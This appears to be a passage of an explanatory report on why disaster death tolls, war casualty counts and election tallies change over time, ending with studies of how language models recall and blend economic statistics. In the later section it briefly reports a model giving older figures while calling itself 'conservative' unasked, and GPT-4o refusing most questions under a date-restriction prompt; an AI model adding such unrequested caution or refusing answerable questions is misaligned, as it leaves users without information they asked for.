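| 2 weeks 4 days | about 1% or less | 18% | 43% | 38% |

Statement's *Tens of Thousands Feared Dead After Venezuela Quakes* (2026) reported that the toll would "most likely" be between 10,000 and 100,000. That was the most likely single bracket, but it had a probability of only 44 percent in the version of the estimate issued a day after the earthquake, so the toll was more likely to fall outside it. The USGS seismologist Paul Earle described the estimate better on the first evening, when he told NPR that deaths could be in the thousands to tens of thousands. The two brackets covering that range had a combined probability of 74 percent in the first version.

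The official toll of 6,509 lies in the 1,000–10,000 bracket, which USGS considered less likely with each of these versions. Either the model overestimated, or the count leaves out thousands of deaths. The number of people still missing could show which, but the sources disagree about that more than about anything else.

### Between 157 and 68,900 missing

Most of the following counts come from AFP's comparison in early August. The highest is from News On AIR's *Death toll in Venezuela’s earthquakes rises to 1,430* (2026).

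| People missing | Who gave the number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 157 | Jorge Rodríguez, 25 June | People reported missing on the first day |
| 1,338 | Governor of La Guaira, about the end of July | Residents missing according to a housing registry |
| 9,000 | Subtraction from Jorge Rodríguez's figures, 30 June | 30,000 in the disaster zone, minus 19,000 who fled or were rescued and about 2,000 dead |
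| 17,790 | The website Venezuela te busca | People not yet found, out of 44,274 reported |
| 29,518 | The website Desaparecidos terremoto Venezuela | People relatives cannot contact, out of 44,418 listed |
| 41,311 | venezuelareports.org | People listed as missing |
| over 50,000 | Tom Fletcher, UN aid chief, first days | An early estimate |
| at least 68,900 | Families, by 28 June | Reports of missing people |

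The first two websites began with almost the same number of reports, 44,274 and 44,418. They differ mainly in how many of those people have since been recorded as found, which depends on whether relatives return to the website to say that someone is safe. The third website's 41,311 looks more like a count of everyone reported than of those still missing.

The lower counts also have problems. The government has not updated its figure of 157 since 25 June. DisasterAWARE's *Venezuela's June 2026 Earthquake Doublet* (2026) reports that the governor of La Guaira cited more than 1,500 missing, so this official has given two different numbers. A registry of residents would also leave out visitors, and Venezuela last held a census in 2011. A diplomatic source told AFP that Fletcher's 50,000 was a miscalculation and that the true number was "around 10,000 or more", but added that no figure was reliable.

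Linda Hornisberger, who leads a Swiss search-and-rescue association, thought most of the missing must be dead, because contact was difficult but not that difficult. The New York Times, in an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), cautioned that lists of the missing can include survivors who were separated from their families.

Whether the USGS model's estimate was too high depends on how many of the missing people died. If everyone on the governor's list of 1,338 had died, the toll in early August would have been about 7,500, still in the bracket below 10,000. If everyone Venezuela te busca still listed as missing had died, it would have been about 24,000.

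These numbers measure different things, so none can replace another. The official toll is a count of bodies, the model estimates how many people such shaking would kill, and the lists record people whose families cannot reach them. If an assistant wrote "between 6,509 and 100,000 people died", the range would not be an estimate of anything, because it would combine a count with the upper end of a bracket from a model.

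### Which deaths count

Several categories of death appear in these reports, often without definitions.

A confirmed death is one that an authority has verified, usually because someone has recovered a body. The authority may not know whose body it is. In July, Jorge Rodríguez said that 315 bodies were still unidentified, about 7 percent of the dead, according to the radio station Zol FM. Relatives of those 315 people may still have them on a missing list, so adding the missing to the dead could count some people twice. Rodríguez declined to update the number of missing people, saying that the authorities give only confirmed figures to avoid speculation, which is a defensible rule for deaths.

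A presumed death is one that an authority has accepted without a body, for example when a court declares a sailor dead after a shipwreck. A missing person is someone whose whereabouts are unknown and who may be alive.

Other terms describe how the disaster caused the death. A direct death results from the force of the event, such as a collapsing wall. An indirect death results from the conditions it leaves behind, as when a power cut stops a patient's ventilator. Excess deaths are a statistical estimate that avoids judging individual cases:

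$$\text{excess deaths} = \text{deaths from all causes} - \text{deaths expected without the disaster}$$

An excess-death estimate is the number of deaths recorded minus the number expected without the disaster. It includes direct and indirect deaths, and it subtracts any that the disaster prevented, such as deaths in road accidents that didn't happen because the roads were closed. It can't identify who died because of the disaster, and it depends on a good estimate of the expected number.

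Hurricane Maria, which hit Puerto Rico in September 2017, shows how much a death toll can depend on the counting method. The official toll was 64 for nearly a year, until the government changed it to 2,975, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Officials had individually attributed the 64 deaths to the storm. The 2,975 was an estimate from a George Washington University study, *Ascertainment of the Estimated Excess Mortality from Hurricane María in Puerto Rico* (2018), which compared the deaths recorded from September 2017 to February 2018 with the number expected from earlier years, allowing for the many people who had left the island. The estimate's 95 percent interval was 2,658 to 3,290.

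A third number had come out a few months earlier in *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (Kishore, Marqués and colleagues, 2018). The Harvard-led team asked 3,299 randomly chosen households who had died, and estimated 4,645 excess deaths between 20 September and 31 December 2017, with a 95 percent interval from 793 to 8,498. The interval is so wide because the households reported only 38 deaths after the storm, and each represented more than 300 deaths across the island. Many news reports gave 4,645 as the toll and left out the interval.

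The two studies are compatible because the estimate of 2,975, though it covers a longer period, lies well inside the survey's interval. The original 64 lies far outside both intervals. The toll rose from 64 to 2,975 because the government changed the scope of the count.

### Why a toll can fall

Death tolls sometimes fall, and readers may suspect a cover-up when they do. Srikanth and Petley (2026), in *Why counting disaster fatalities is harder than it looks*, imagine a disaster whose toll is 20 in the first report, 27 by evening and 23 the next day. A week later, some of the missing turn out to be alive and some of the injured have died. They argue that choosing the latest number isn't enough, because someone must first decide what the event was, which deaths it caused and what evidence is good enough.

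Casualty counts probably fall most often because early lists include survivors or name the same person twice. New York City's count of people dead or missing at the World Trade Center passed 6,000 in September 2001. Officials spent months removing duplicate names and people who had been elsewhere, and the number of victims is now 2,753.

Officials may also find that they counted a body in the wrong category. Israel first said that about 1,400 people had died in the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, and in November it lowered its count of victims to about 1,200. A foreign ministry spokesman explained that some of the unidentified bodies had turned out to be those of attackers.

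A toll may also appear to fall when nobody has revised it down. Someone who read the government's 6,509 in August and PAHO's 6,301 in September could conclude that officials had removed 208 names, when PAHO's page only carried an older count. An assistant needs the producer's explanation of a decrease, or at least the producer's own dated release, before it tells a user that a toll has been revised down.

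### Estimating the deaths not yet reported

During an epidemic or a long heatwave, people die every day, but the reports arrive late. Statisticians can produce a nowcast, an estimate of the eventual total from incomplete reports. In *Improving Epidemic Analyses with Privacy-Preserving Integration of Sensitive Data*, Guan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) write $y_t^{(T)}$ for the value for day $t$ as reported by day $T$. They aim to estimate $y_t^{(t_f)}$, where $t_f$ is a date late enough for the reports to have settled.

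Suppose a health ministry receives every report within two days of the death. On Thursday night it has these numbers:

| Day of death | Reported the same day | Reported one day later | Reported two days later | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 18 | 22 | 10 | 50 |
| Tuesday | 26 | 22 | 12 | 60 |
| Wednesday | 30 | 30 | not yet known | 60 |
| Thursday | 32 | not yet known | not yet known | 32 |

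In the last column, deaths seem to have almost halved on Thursday. To correct for the delay, the ministry first calculates how much a day's total grows between the second and third evenings. The combined total for Monday and Tuesday grew from 40 + 48 = 88 to 50 + 60 = 110, a factor of 1.25. Between the first and second evenings, the combined total for Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday grew from 74 to 148, a factor of 2.

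Only the last step applies to Wednesday's 60 deaths, so the estimate is 60 × 1.25 = 75. Both steps apply to Thursday's 32, which gives 32 × 2 × 1.25 = 80. The nowcast for the four days is 50 + 60 + 75 + 80 = 265, compared with 202 deaths reported so far, and the estimated daily deaths are rising.

In the table, the ministry received 32 + 30 + 12 = 74 reports on Thursday, which a headline could call "74 deaths on Thursday". Thursday's deaths could therefore appear as 32 (the number of Thursday's deaths reported so far), 74 (the number of reports that arrived on Thursday) or 80 (the estimate of how many people died that day).

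The nowcast for Thursday is fragile because it multiplies a small number by 2.5. Same-day reports made up 36 percent of the eventual total for Monday and 43 percent for Tuesday. Applying those shares to Thursday's 32 reports gives estimates from 74 to 89. The estimate would be badly wrong if Friday were a public holiday, or if hospitals had just cleared a backlog.

More elaborate methods learn the pattern of delays from past data. One method, which Guan and colleagues tested on COVID-19 infections, combines a neural network with a model of how the disease spreads. When private data such as card transactions or hospital admissions were added, its typical error was more than 20 percent lower than a standard neural network's in Bogotá and almost 82 percent lower in the United States. The gap between the two places suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the data. A method that works for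 infections also may not work as well for deaths.

A nowcast of this kind would have been of little use in Venezuela. Nearly all the victims died on the same evening, so there were no earlier days with complete reports to learn from. A forecaster could borrow the pattern of reporting delays from other earthquakes, but the delay depends on how many buildings fell and how many crews came to dig.

### Conflicting tolls on social media

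Starbird, Maddock and colleagues (2014), in *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes*, traced a false story on Twitter that a girl had died while running in the 2013 Boston Marathon. They found 90,668 posts that spread the story and 2,046 that corrected it, or about 44 to 1. The rumour was about one invented victim rather than a casualty count, but the ratio suggests that counting posts is a poor way to choose between two numbers.

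In *Near-real-time Earthquake-induced Fatality Estimation using Crowdsourced Data and Large-Language Models* (2023), Wang, Engler and colleagues, including USGS scientists, describe a system for extracting death tolls from social media automatically. A language model first searches posts in many languages for claims about deaths. A second program then weighs conflicting claims to estimate the current toll, and a third uses that estimate to update a forecast of the final toll.

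The second step is the hardest. On the evening of 25 June, a program might have found four claims about Venezuela: 164, 188, 235 and an invented rumour of 5,000. Their average, 1,397, is useless. The median, about 212, is closer, but nobody reported that number. A program does better if it learns which sources have been accurate before, counts a thousand copies of one post as a single claim, and considers when each claim was made. It would then probably choose 235, the latest official count.

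Designers can also add a rule that a cumulative toll cannot go down. This filters out old posts that are still circulating, but would also reject a real downward correction such as Israel's in November 2023.

Wang and colleagues ran their system in real time on earthquakes in 2021 and 2022, and found its speed and accuracy comparable to those of USGS staff who collected reports by hand. This is encouraging for using an assistant to follow a toll through hundreds of posts. But a system can match the published reports without establishing how many people died, and in Venezuela people dispute the published reports.

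### When a party to a war keeps the count

In July 2026, five months into the war with Iran, the Pentagon lowered its official figures for US military personnel killed and wounded in the conflict, according to RFE/RL's *Pentagon Revises Casualty Figures, Sparking Transparency Debate*.

A lower figure can be an honest correction. Military records separate deaths and injuries caused by the enemy from those caused by accidents or illness, and an investigation may move a case from one category to the other. Two units may also have reported the same person. The argument against trusting such a change is that the Pentagon is counting casualties in its own war, and an outsider who sees only a smaller total can't tell reclassification from concealment. The Pentagon could answer much of that objection by publishing how many cases moved and why.

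Military counts can also start too low without any deception. After Iranian missiles hit Al Asad air base in Iraq in January 2020, President Trump said no Americans had been harmed. By 10 February the Pentagon had counted 109 service members with traumatic brain injuries, whose symptoms can take days to appear. The Pentagon and its critics could still argue about whether a mild concussion should count as a war wound.

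The longest dispute of this kind concerns Gaza, where the health ministry is part of a government run by Hamas. Israeli officials have objected that Hamas has an interest in a high toll, that the ministry doesn't separate fighters from civilians, and that its lists contain errors. The ministry's defenders point to earlier wars, such as the one in 2014, for which the ministry counted 2,310 deaths and the UN counted 2,251, a difference of less than 3 percent.

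In May 2024 a change in a UN table intensified the argument over Gaza's death toll. On 6 May, OCHA listed more than 9,500 women and 14,500 children among some 34,700 dead. Two days later its table listed 4,959 women and 7,797 children, although the total had risen slightly. OCHA had replaced the Gaza government media office's estimate for all the dead with a breakdown of the 24,686 people whom the health ministry had fully identified. Some commentators wrongly concluded that the UN had halved the toll.

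Still, the critics' objection had some merit. Women and children made up about 69 percent of the dead in the first table and 52 percent in the second. Some of that difference arises because the second table lists elderly people separately, but they were only 8 percent of the total. The change in scope explains why the numbers fell, but it doesn't settle whether the media office had overstated the proportion of women and children.

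Jamaluddine, Abukmail and colleagues (2025) checked the total by a different route, in *Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip from Oct 7, 2023, to June 30, 2024*. They compared three lists of names: the ministry's hospital records, an online survey in which families reported deaths, and obituaries on social media. The method, called capture–recapture, uses the overlap between lists to estimate how many people are on none of them. With two lists of $n_1$ and $n_2$ names, of which $m$ appear on both, the simplest estimate of the total is

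$$N = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

If one list has 600 names, another has 400, and 240 are on both, then the first list includes 60 percent of the names on the second. If it also includes 60 percent of all deaths, the total is 1,000. This assumes that being on one list doesn't make a person more likely to be on the other. When it does, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low.

Jamaluddine and colleagues used three lists and a more flexible model to estimate 64,260 deaths from injuries up to 30 June 2024, with a 95 percent interval from 55,298 to 78,525. The ministry's toll for the same period was 37,877, so it had probably missed about 41 percent of these deaths, whatever interest it had in a high number. The estimate doesn't show how many of the dead were fighters, because none of the three lists records that.

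## How a partial vote count becomes a result

A vote count has a definite end, unlike a count of earthquake deaths, which may never be final. Officials know what counts as a vote, and the law sets a date by which they must declare a result. Until then, an assistant that reports "the result" could mean any of four things.

The tally is the number of votes officials have counted so far for each candidate. The expected vote is an estimate of the total number of votes cast, and the share counted is the number of votes counted so far divided by that estimate. A race call is a news organisation's declaration that a candidate has won. Certification is the step in which election officials make the totals official, and only certification has legal force.

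In the United States, local officials publish unofficial totals on election night and certify them later, as Henderson (2026) explains in *How Election Results Are Counted, Called and Certified*. No federal agency adds up those totals. The Associated Press (AP) has done so since 1848, according to its page *Our role in U.S. Elections*. Certification can take up to a month, according to an AP explainer carried by WPLN, a Nashville radio station, so until then most readers depend on news organisations to learn who won.

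### Nineteen days in North Carolina

On 3 November 2026, the Democrat Chuck Hubbard challenged the Republican Virginia Foxx in North Carolina's 5th congressional district, which Foxx had represented for more than 20 years. Hubbard's supporters learned at about one the next morning that he had gone ahead by 99 votes, according to The Charlotte Focal's *Hubbard Leads Foxx by 99 Votes in NC-5 as Race Remains Uncalled* (2026).

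On 5 November, the Raleigh News & Observer wrote that Foxx had "lost", with all precincts reporting. Political Wire's *Virginia Foxx Trails by Slim Margin* (2026) quoted the sentence the same day. But county officials still had to check provisional ballots, which people cast when officials can't confirm on the spot that the voter is eligible. Craver's *Foxx's reelection fate may come down to nearly 3,000 provisional ballots* reported 3,004 of them in the district's ten counties, about thirty times Hubbard's lead. Some were for other House races, because 1,606 were in Guilford County, which three House districts share.

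| Date (2026) | Hubbard's lead | Share counted, as reported | AP race call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 November | 99 | all precincts | none |
| 17 November | 331 | not given | none |
| 22 November | 330 | 99% of the expected vote | Hubbard |

The second lead comes from WSOC-TV's *Rep. Virginia Foxx requests recount in narrow congressional race* (2026) and the third from Inquisitr's *Virginia Foxx concedes North Carolina House race to Chuck Hubbard* (2026). The recount seems to have changed the lead by one vote. Hubbard gained the other 232 votes earlier, while counties were processing provisional ballots. The News & Observer had named the right winner, but did so when the uncounted ballots could still have reversed the result.

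Reports of the final margin also differed. Inquisitr gave 330 votes out of 287,000, while ABC News' *Democrat Chuck Hubbard wins recount in North Carolina US House race* (2026) gave fewer than 300 on the same day. ABC News may have used an older tally or calculated the margin from its rounded percentages, 48.7 and 48.6, which differ by 287 votes out of 287,000.

The share counted appears to have fallen from 100 percent to 99 percent over seventeen days because the first figure is a share of precincts and the second is a share of votes, not because any ballots were lost.

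### How the AP estimates what is left

A precinct is the area served by one polling place. News organisations used to track a count by the percentage of precincts that had reported. An AP explainer from 2024, carried by Newsday, describes why this no longer works well. Precincts differ in size, and some states mark a precinct as reporting when it has sent in only part of its votes. Other states assign all their early and mail votes to one separate precinct, or leave them out of the measure. A state can therefore show nearly all its precincts as complete while many ballots remain uncounted.

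The AP estimates the expected vote for each race. It starts with turnout in earlier elections, changes in population, voter registration and how competitive the race is, then adds data on how many people have already voted early or by mail. On election night, it updates the estimate as officials report turnout and votes.

The expected vote is a real-time estimate of turnout, so it can be wrong. In an example from Newsday's explainer, officials first report an election-day turnout of 1 million and later revise it to 1.2 million. If they have counted 600,000 of those votes, the share counted drops from 60 to 50 percent, even though the number of votes counted hasn't changed. The number of mail ballots stays uncertain for longer because some states accept ballots that arrive after election day.

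*How we declare winners*, which the Associated Press (AP) updated on 30 October 2026, defines the moment of victory as the point at which the trailing candidates no longer have a path to win, so the share of votes counted does not decide when the AP calls a race. To judge whether that point has come, the AP looks at how many ballots remain, where they are and how people cast them, according to another AP explainer on the website of Action News Jax, a Florida television station. In a general election, the AP may enter up to 21,000 vote count updates in an hour.

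The AP also says it never makes projections or names a "likely" winner. ABC News and Inquisitr wrote that the AP had "projected" Hubbard's victory, which makes the call sound less certain than the AP meant it to be. The AP doesn't consider other organisations' calls when making its own, and it doesn't automatically call a race when a candidate concedes. Foxx conceded on the day the AP called the race, but the recount had also just finished.

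A race may be uncalled because it's too early, with many votes still to count, or because it's too close, with few votes left and a tiny margin. The AP never called Florida in the 2000 presidential election because the race was too close. Hubbard's race was also very close, with a final margin of about a tenth of a percentage point.

Meanwhile, the AP had called control of the House of Representatives for the Democrats early on 4 November, according to News From The States' *Democrats win sizable US House majority amid sweep of close races* (2026). The Democrats had won the 218 seats they needed without Hubbard's.

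An assistant can use the AP's record to judge how far to trust its race calls. The AP reports that in 2024 it was right in every race for president, governor, Senate and House, and in 99.9 percent of all races. It calls about 5,000 races in a general election, so that rate implies about five mistakes, all in less prominent contests. These figures are the AP's own, but a wrong call for Congress would be hard to hide.

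### Why the first votes differ from the last

If officials shuffled all the ballots in a state before counting them, early tallies would be a very good guide to the final result. Suppose people cast 100,000 votes for two candidates and officials had counted a random 60,000. The lead in the tally would have a margin of error of about half a percentage point, so an eight-point lead would be almost certain to hold.

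Officials count in whatever order law and logistics allow. A rural county with a few thousand ballots may finish before midnight, while a city may need days. Mail ballots take longer because staff have to check signatures and open envelopes. In recent US elections, mail ballots have tended to favour Democrats, while votes cast in person on election day have tended to favour Republicans. A state that counts its mail ballots first may therefore show an early Democratic lead that shrinks, and a state that counts them last may show an early Republican lead that shrinks.

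California is a familiar example of the second pattern. *The 'red mirage'* (Sabalow, 2026) says that in close races in almost every major election there, Republicans do better in the early returns than in the final ones. Leads changed after election day in the state's June 2026 primary, and *Another lead change?* (Cramer, 2026) described this as not unusual for California.

The law professor Edward Foley calls the movement of the vote count towards Democrats after election night the "blue shift". It was especially large in Pennsylvania in 2020, when Donald Trump led by nearly 700,000 votes at one point after election night and lost the state by about 80,000. Many more people, most of them Democrats, had voted by mail because of the pandemic, and state law didn't let officials open those ballots before election day.

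A rule such as "late votes favour Democrats" would have misled anyone following Arizona's presidential count in 2020. Joe Biden's lead shrank for days after the AP called the state for him, and he won by only 10,457 votes. Officials had counted many of the mail ballots early, and those that voters handed in at the last minute were better for Trump.

The order of counting can affect who leads early, even where hardly anyone votes by mail. In the second round of Brazil's presidential election in 2022, voters used electronic machines and officials counted nearly all the votes the same evening. Jair Bolsonaro led until about two thirds of the votes were in, when Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva overtook him as more results came from the north-east, where Lula was strong. Lula won with 50.9 percent.

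These shifts can look suspicious to someone who has only seen the tally. PBS News' *When will we know 2026 midterm election results?* (2026) describes false claims, made after past elections, that late "ballot dumps" or "suitcases" of ballots were signs of fraud. Researchers have tested whether warning voters in advance about a slow count protects their trust in it.

### Losing from eight points ahead

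In a hypothetical race between Adams and Baker, the expected vote is 100,000. At midnight officials have counted 60,000, and Adams leads 54 percent to 46, or 32,400 votes to 27,600.

Baker is 4,800 votes behind with 40,000 left to count. To draw level, Baker needs half of those 40,000 plus half of the deficit, which is 20,000 + 2,400 = 22,400 votes, or 56 percent. More generally, if $f$ is the share counted and $L$ is the lead as a share of the votes counted, the trailing candidate needs a share $s$ of the remaining votes such that

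$$s > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{fL}{2(1-f)}$$

With $f = 0.6$ and $L = 0.08$, the right-hand side is 0.56. Baker has to win the remaining votes by more than 12 points after losing the first 60,000 by 8, which would be nearly impossible if the ballots were counted in random order.

But suppose 30,000 of the remaining ballots came by mail, and Baker wins 62 percent of those. The other 10,000 are election-day votes from a slow county, where Baker gets 45 percent.

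| | Counted by midnight | Mail ballots | Slow county | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 32,400 | 11,400 | 5,500 | 49,300 |
| Baker | 27,600 | 18,600 | 4,500 | 50,700 |

Baker wins by 1,400 votes. If all 40,000 remaining ballots had been election-day votes that split like those in the slow county, Adams would have won easily. The midnight tally and the share of ballots counted are the same in both cases, but a careful race caller would wait in the first and might well call the race for Adams in the second. An assistant that has only those two numbers can't tell which case it is in.

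The target of 56 percent also depends on the expected vote. If people cast 90,000 votes, only 30,000 remain and Baker needs 58 percent of them. If they cast 120,000, Baker needs 54 percent. An eight-point lead becomes mathematically safe only when officials have counted about 93 percent of the votes, because Baker could then win every remaining vote and still lose. Race callers can often declare a winner much earlier, since they know roughly how the remaining ballots will split.

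### When a certified result changes

Certification usually settles a result, but in Ohio's 44th state House district the count changed afterward. On 23 November 2026, officials certified that the Republican Edward Schimmel had won by 40 votes, a margin narrow enough to trigger an automatic recount. On 1 December, Lucas County revealed that it had left out 2,567 early votes when its staff rebuilt the election database (Carbonaro, 2026, *Ohio election flips to Democrat after officials found uncounted ballots*). The corrected count put the Democrat David Fournier ahead by 312 votes, and the county planned another recount for 3 December.

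Fournier gained a net 352 votes from the missing ballots. If each ballot contained a vote for one of the two candidates, about 57 percent went to Fournier. These ballots came from two days of early voting, so they were not a random sample, and neither were the ones officials had already counted.

The provisional ballots in North Carolina were an expected source of change, and anyone reporting the tally on 5 November could have mentioned them. The Ohio error was like a statistics office's correction of a mistake, which no revision calendar can list in advance. Between 23 November and 1 December, the best available answer, that Schimmel had won the certified count, was wrong.

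Other contests from the same day were still open in December, for different reasons. *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats* (Skinner, 2026) listed Minnesota's 1st congressional district, where the Democrat Jake Johnson led by 324 votes and officials expected to certify the recount on 8 December. In a Texas legislative race, the margin was seven votes. The article also listed two Louisiana congressional districts where no candidate had won a majority, so voters will choose again in run-offs on 12 December. The Minnesota and Louisiana races are all "not yet called", but more counting can settle only the Minnesota race.

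### Vote counts inside ChatGPT

In 2024, people who asked ChatGPT for US election results saw a message encouraging them to check sources such as the AP and Reuters, and OpenAI did not offer vote counts of its own. According to OpenAI (2024), about 2 million responses included the message on election day and the day after.

OpenAI arranged to show the AP's live counts in ChatGPT for the 2026 elections in the United States and Brazil, as Axios' *OpenAI readies cyber, misinformation defenses ahead of elections* reported in May. Users no longer had to leave the conversation to find a tally.

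The feed removes much of the risk of repeating an old number. Someone who searched for the North Carolina race in late November could find leads of 99, 330, 331 and "fewer than 300" votes, all on pages that were reasonable when published. A feed supplies one current tally from one compiler, and the language model doesn't have to add up county totals.

OpenAI's announcement mentions vote counts but does not say whether ChatGPT also receives the AP's race calls or its estimate of the expected vote. If the model receives only a tally, it may report "Hubbard has more votes" as "Hubbard won", which the AP took nineteen days to declare. Even if the model has all the AP's data, its wording can mislead. On 6 November, "Hubbard leads by 99 votes" was accurate, but a reader could have taken it as the outcome. A fuller answer would have added that the AP had not declared a winner and that counties still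 had up to 3,004 provisional ballots to check.

A news agency's feed doesn't determine the official result, and in Ohio even the certified result was wrong for eight days. An assistant answering questions about a close race in December needs to check the election office's latest notice as well as the feed.

Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, showed live AP vote counts on a special election page in November 2024. Google restricted Gemini from answering many election questions that year, and has since announced a general real-time news feed from AP for Gemini. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, like OpenAI, has promoted a partnership to supply its chatbot with trusted election information. Such a partnership may cover only ballots and candidates, which wouldn't help the chatbot report a vote count.

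No published test appears to have measured how assistants reported the results on the night of 3 November 2026. The audits before the election covered voting rules and candidates. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026), for example, describes an audit of 151,872 answers. A test of election-night answers would have to compare each one with what officials had counted at the time. If an assistant had announced on 5 November that Hubbard had won, it would have done so 17 days before the AP did, but anyone grading the answer in December would have marked it correct.

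## How assistants come to give an old or mixed figure

An assistant that announced Hubbard's victory on 5 November could have accurately copied the report from a reputable newspaper. An assistant could also give an outdated figure because its language model learned an old number in training, or because its search returned an old page. Or it could find the right number but leave out the words that marked it as provisional.

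Researchers have measured fairly precisely the errors assistants make when they answer from memory. They have also often tested assistants that search, but rarely on figures that were still changing. There is little direct evidence about assistants dropping qualifiers from the figures they report.

### What one model remembered of the economy

*Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve Board working paper (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025), tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 on its recall of US economic statistics. The model couldn't search, so every number came from its training data, which ended in April 2024.

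The researchers asked the model for quarterly values of four series, going back to the 1940s. In the main prompt, they asked for the fully revised value of, say, GDP growth in a given quarter, and told the model to reason step by step and finish with a single number. They asked each question ten times and averaged the answers.

The table shows the typical error in percentage points. This is the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared error, which gives large misses more weight.

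| Series | 1950s | 1990s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Consumer price inflation | 1.46 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Growth in real GDP | 3.68 | 1.12 | 1.07 |
| Growth in industrial production | 13.45 | 3.74 | 2.60 |

The model gave recent unemployment rates almost exactly. Its GDP growth rates for the 2010s were typically off by a percentage point, when the economy grew by a little over 2 percent a year. Its figures showed recessions and recoveries but missed most of the quarterly swings.

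Its answers also varied when the researchers repeated a question about GDP growth in the same quarter, typically differing from their average by about 0.8 of a percentage point. Two users who asked the same question on the same day could therefore have received clearly different growth rates.

For most of the series, errors roughly doubled over the year or so before the training cutoff. Crane and colleagues suggest that less text about those months existed when Anthropic collected the data, because books and academic papers take months or years to appear. The newest figures a model learned are also the ones that producers are most likely to revise.

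### A blend of two releases

In a second experiment, Crane and colleagues asked the model for GDP growth as the government had first published it. For the 2010s, the typical error was 0.55 percentage points, about half the error for fully revised growth. The model was more accurate on figures that the Bureau of Economic Analysis had since replaced than on the revised ones. A likely reason is that newspapers cover the first release and mostly ignore the revisions.

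The researchers then checked whether the model kept the two versions apart. Write $F$ for the first published growth rate, $R$ for the fully revised one and $M$ for the model's answer. For 1980–2019, the weighted averages that best matched the answers were

$$M \approx 0.41F + 0.59R \quad \text{when they asked for the revised value}$$

$$M \approx 0.66F + 0.34R \quad \text{when they asked for the first value}$$

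A model that kept the versions separate would put all the weight on $R$ for the revised value and all of it on $F$ for the first release. Suppose the government first reported growth of 2.0 percent and later revised it to 3.0 percent. The formulas give 2.6 percent for the revised value and 2.3 percent for the first release, but the government never published either number.

The formulas describe a tendency over many quarters, and single answers differ from them by about 1.4 points. An average of ten answers also doesn't show how the blend arises. The model may produce an in-between number each time, or it may give the first release in some answers and the revised value in others, in which case a user could at least find the number in an old press release.

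Models are likely to blend figures from different releases because much of their training text about a quarter's growth doesn't identify the release, which leaves them little basis for telling the versions apart.

Crane and colleagues also looked for blending between neighbouring quarters. This time they told the model not to use data from after the quarter in question. If it followed that instruction, its answer should not depend on whether the next quarter was better or worse than professional forecasters had expected.

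A simple comparison found no such link. A link appeared when the researchers controlled for actual growth in the current quarter and the two before it, and for forecasters' expectations for the next quarter. In data from 1990 to 2024, excluding 2020, each point of unexpected growth in the next quarter was associated with an answer for the current quarter that was about 0.16 of a point higher. The link was stronger for 1960–1989, but not significant over the whole period with 2020 included. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, which seems right because the result depends so much on the choice of years and controls.

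Other models may remember much more. In *The Memorization Problem* (2025), Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for the first published estimate of each month's change in US payrolls. Its average error rounded to zero for the 108 months from October 2014 to September 2023, but was 97 percent for months after its training data ended.

A model that remembers first releases almost perfectly can still give an outdated figure. If it had memorised the first estimate for May 2025, it would report that the US gained 139,000 jobs that month, though by August the BLS had cut its estimate to 19,000.

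### Remembering when a figure came out

An assistant could partly make up for an old number if it could identify when a newer one had appeared. Crane and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 3.5 on this for 13 monthly US indicators. For every day in a 60-week period starting on 1 January 2014, they told the model to assume it was 5 p.m. that day and asked which month the latest release covered. They asked each question ten times.

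They marked a day as a problem for an indicator if more than half of the answers named a report that wasn't out yet. This happened on fewer than 7 percent of days for consumer prices and on fewer still for every other indicator. But the errors fell on different days for different indicators, so the model was wrong in this way about at least one of the 13 indicators on 20.2 percent of days.

The errors show that the model had learned the usual timetable better than the actual dates. The BLS normally publishes its jobs report on the first Friday of the month. In January 2015 it published on the second Friday, the 9th, but the model confidently placed the release a week earlier.

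The model more often made the opposite mistake, naming an old report when a newer one was available. In some answers it said it was being conservative, although nobody had asked it to be. The researchers then told it to name the newer report whenever it was at least 51 percent sure. This made it more accurate for construction spending but less accurate for consumer prices, where it now too often named reports that hadn't come out yet.

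These indicators come out on a fairly regular schedule, which helps a model estimate whether a newer figure exists. It has much less evidence about whether a government has updated a death toll in the past few hours.

### Why "answer as of last year" does not work reliably

Someone who wants an earlier vintage of a figure might ask a model to ignore everything after a certain date. The model still retains whatever it learned about later events, because the instruction changes the question but not the model's parameters.

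Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010 and then asked it for GDP growth in each quarter from 2011 to 2023. They varied where the instruction appeared, using the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and the user message, which is what the user types.

| Where the instruction appeared | Quarters answered | Quarters refused | Right about whether growth exceeded 2.5% |
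|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 50 | 1 | 98% |
| User message only | 18 | 32 | 67% |
| Both | 13 | 38 | 69% |

When the instruction was only in the system prompt, GPT-4o was as accurate for dates after 2010 as for earlier ones. For six quarters that actually came after its training data, it was right 40 percent of the time.

The other two rows look better, because the model mostly refused and was less accurate when it did answer. Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that even this doesn't show that the instruction worked, because poor answers could come either from a model that couldn't use its later knowledge or from one that remembered the truth and imitated a forecaster from 2010.

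*Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026), by two economists at the Bank of Russia, describes a way to test whether a model obeys an instruction to ignore later knowledge, without needing to know the right answer. The economists gave a model three real statistics from May 2005, told it that the date was 15 May 2005, and asked for a forecast one year ahead. They then repeated the request with the same statistics but gave the date as 15 February 2030. Both prompts forbade any knowledge of the world after May 2002. If the model obeyed, the two sets of forecasts should look alike, since it had the same information in both cases.

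The test covered 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, with 100 forecasts for each version of each prompt. All three models tested (Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1) failed for interest rates, inflation and growth. The gaps were widest around the financial crisis and the pandemic. Given the statistics for November 2008, for example, the models forecast lower numbers when they were also given the real date, mostly because they identified a recession.

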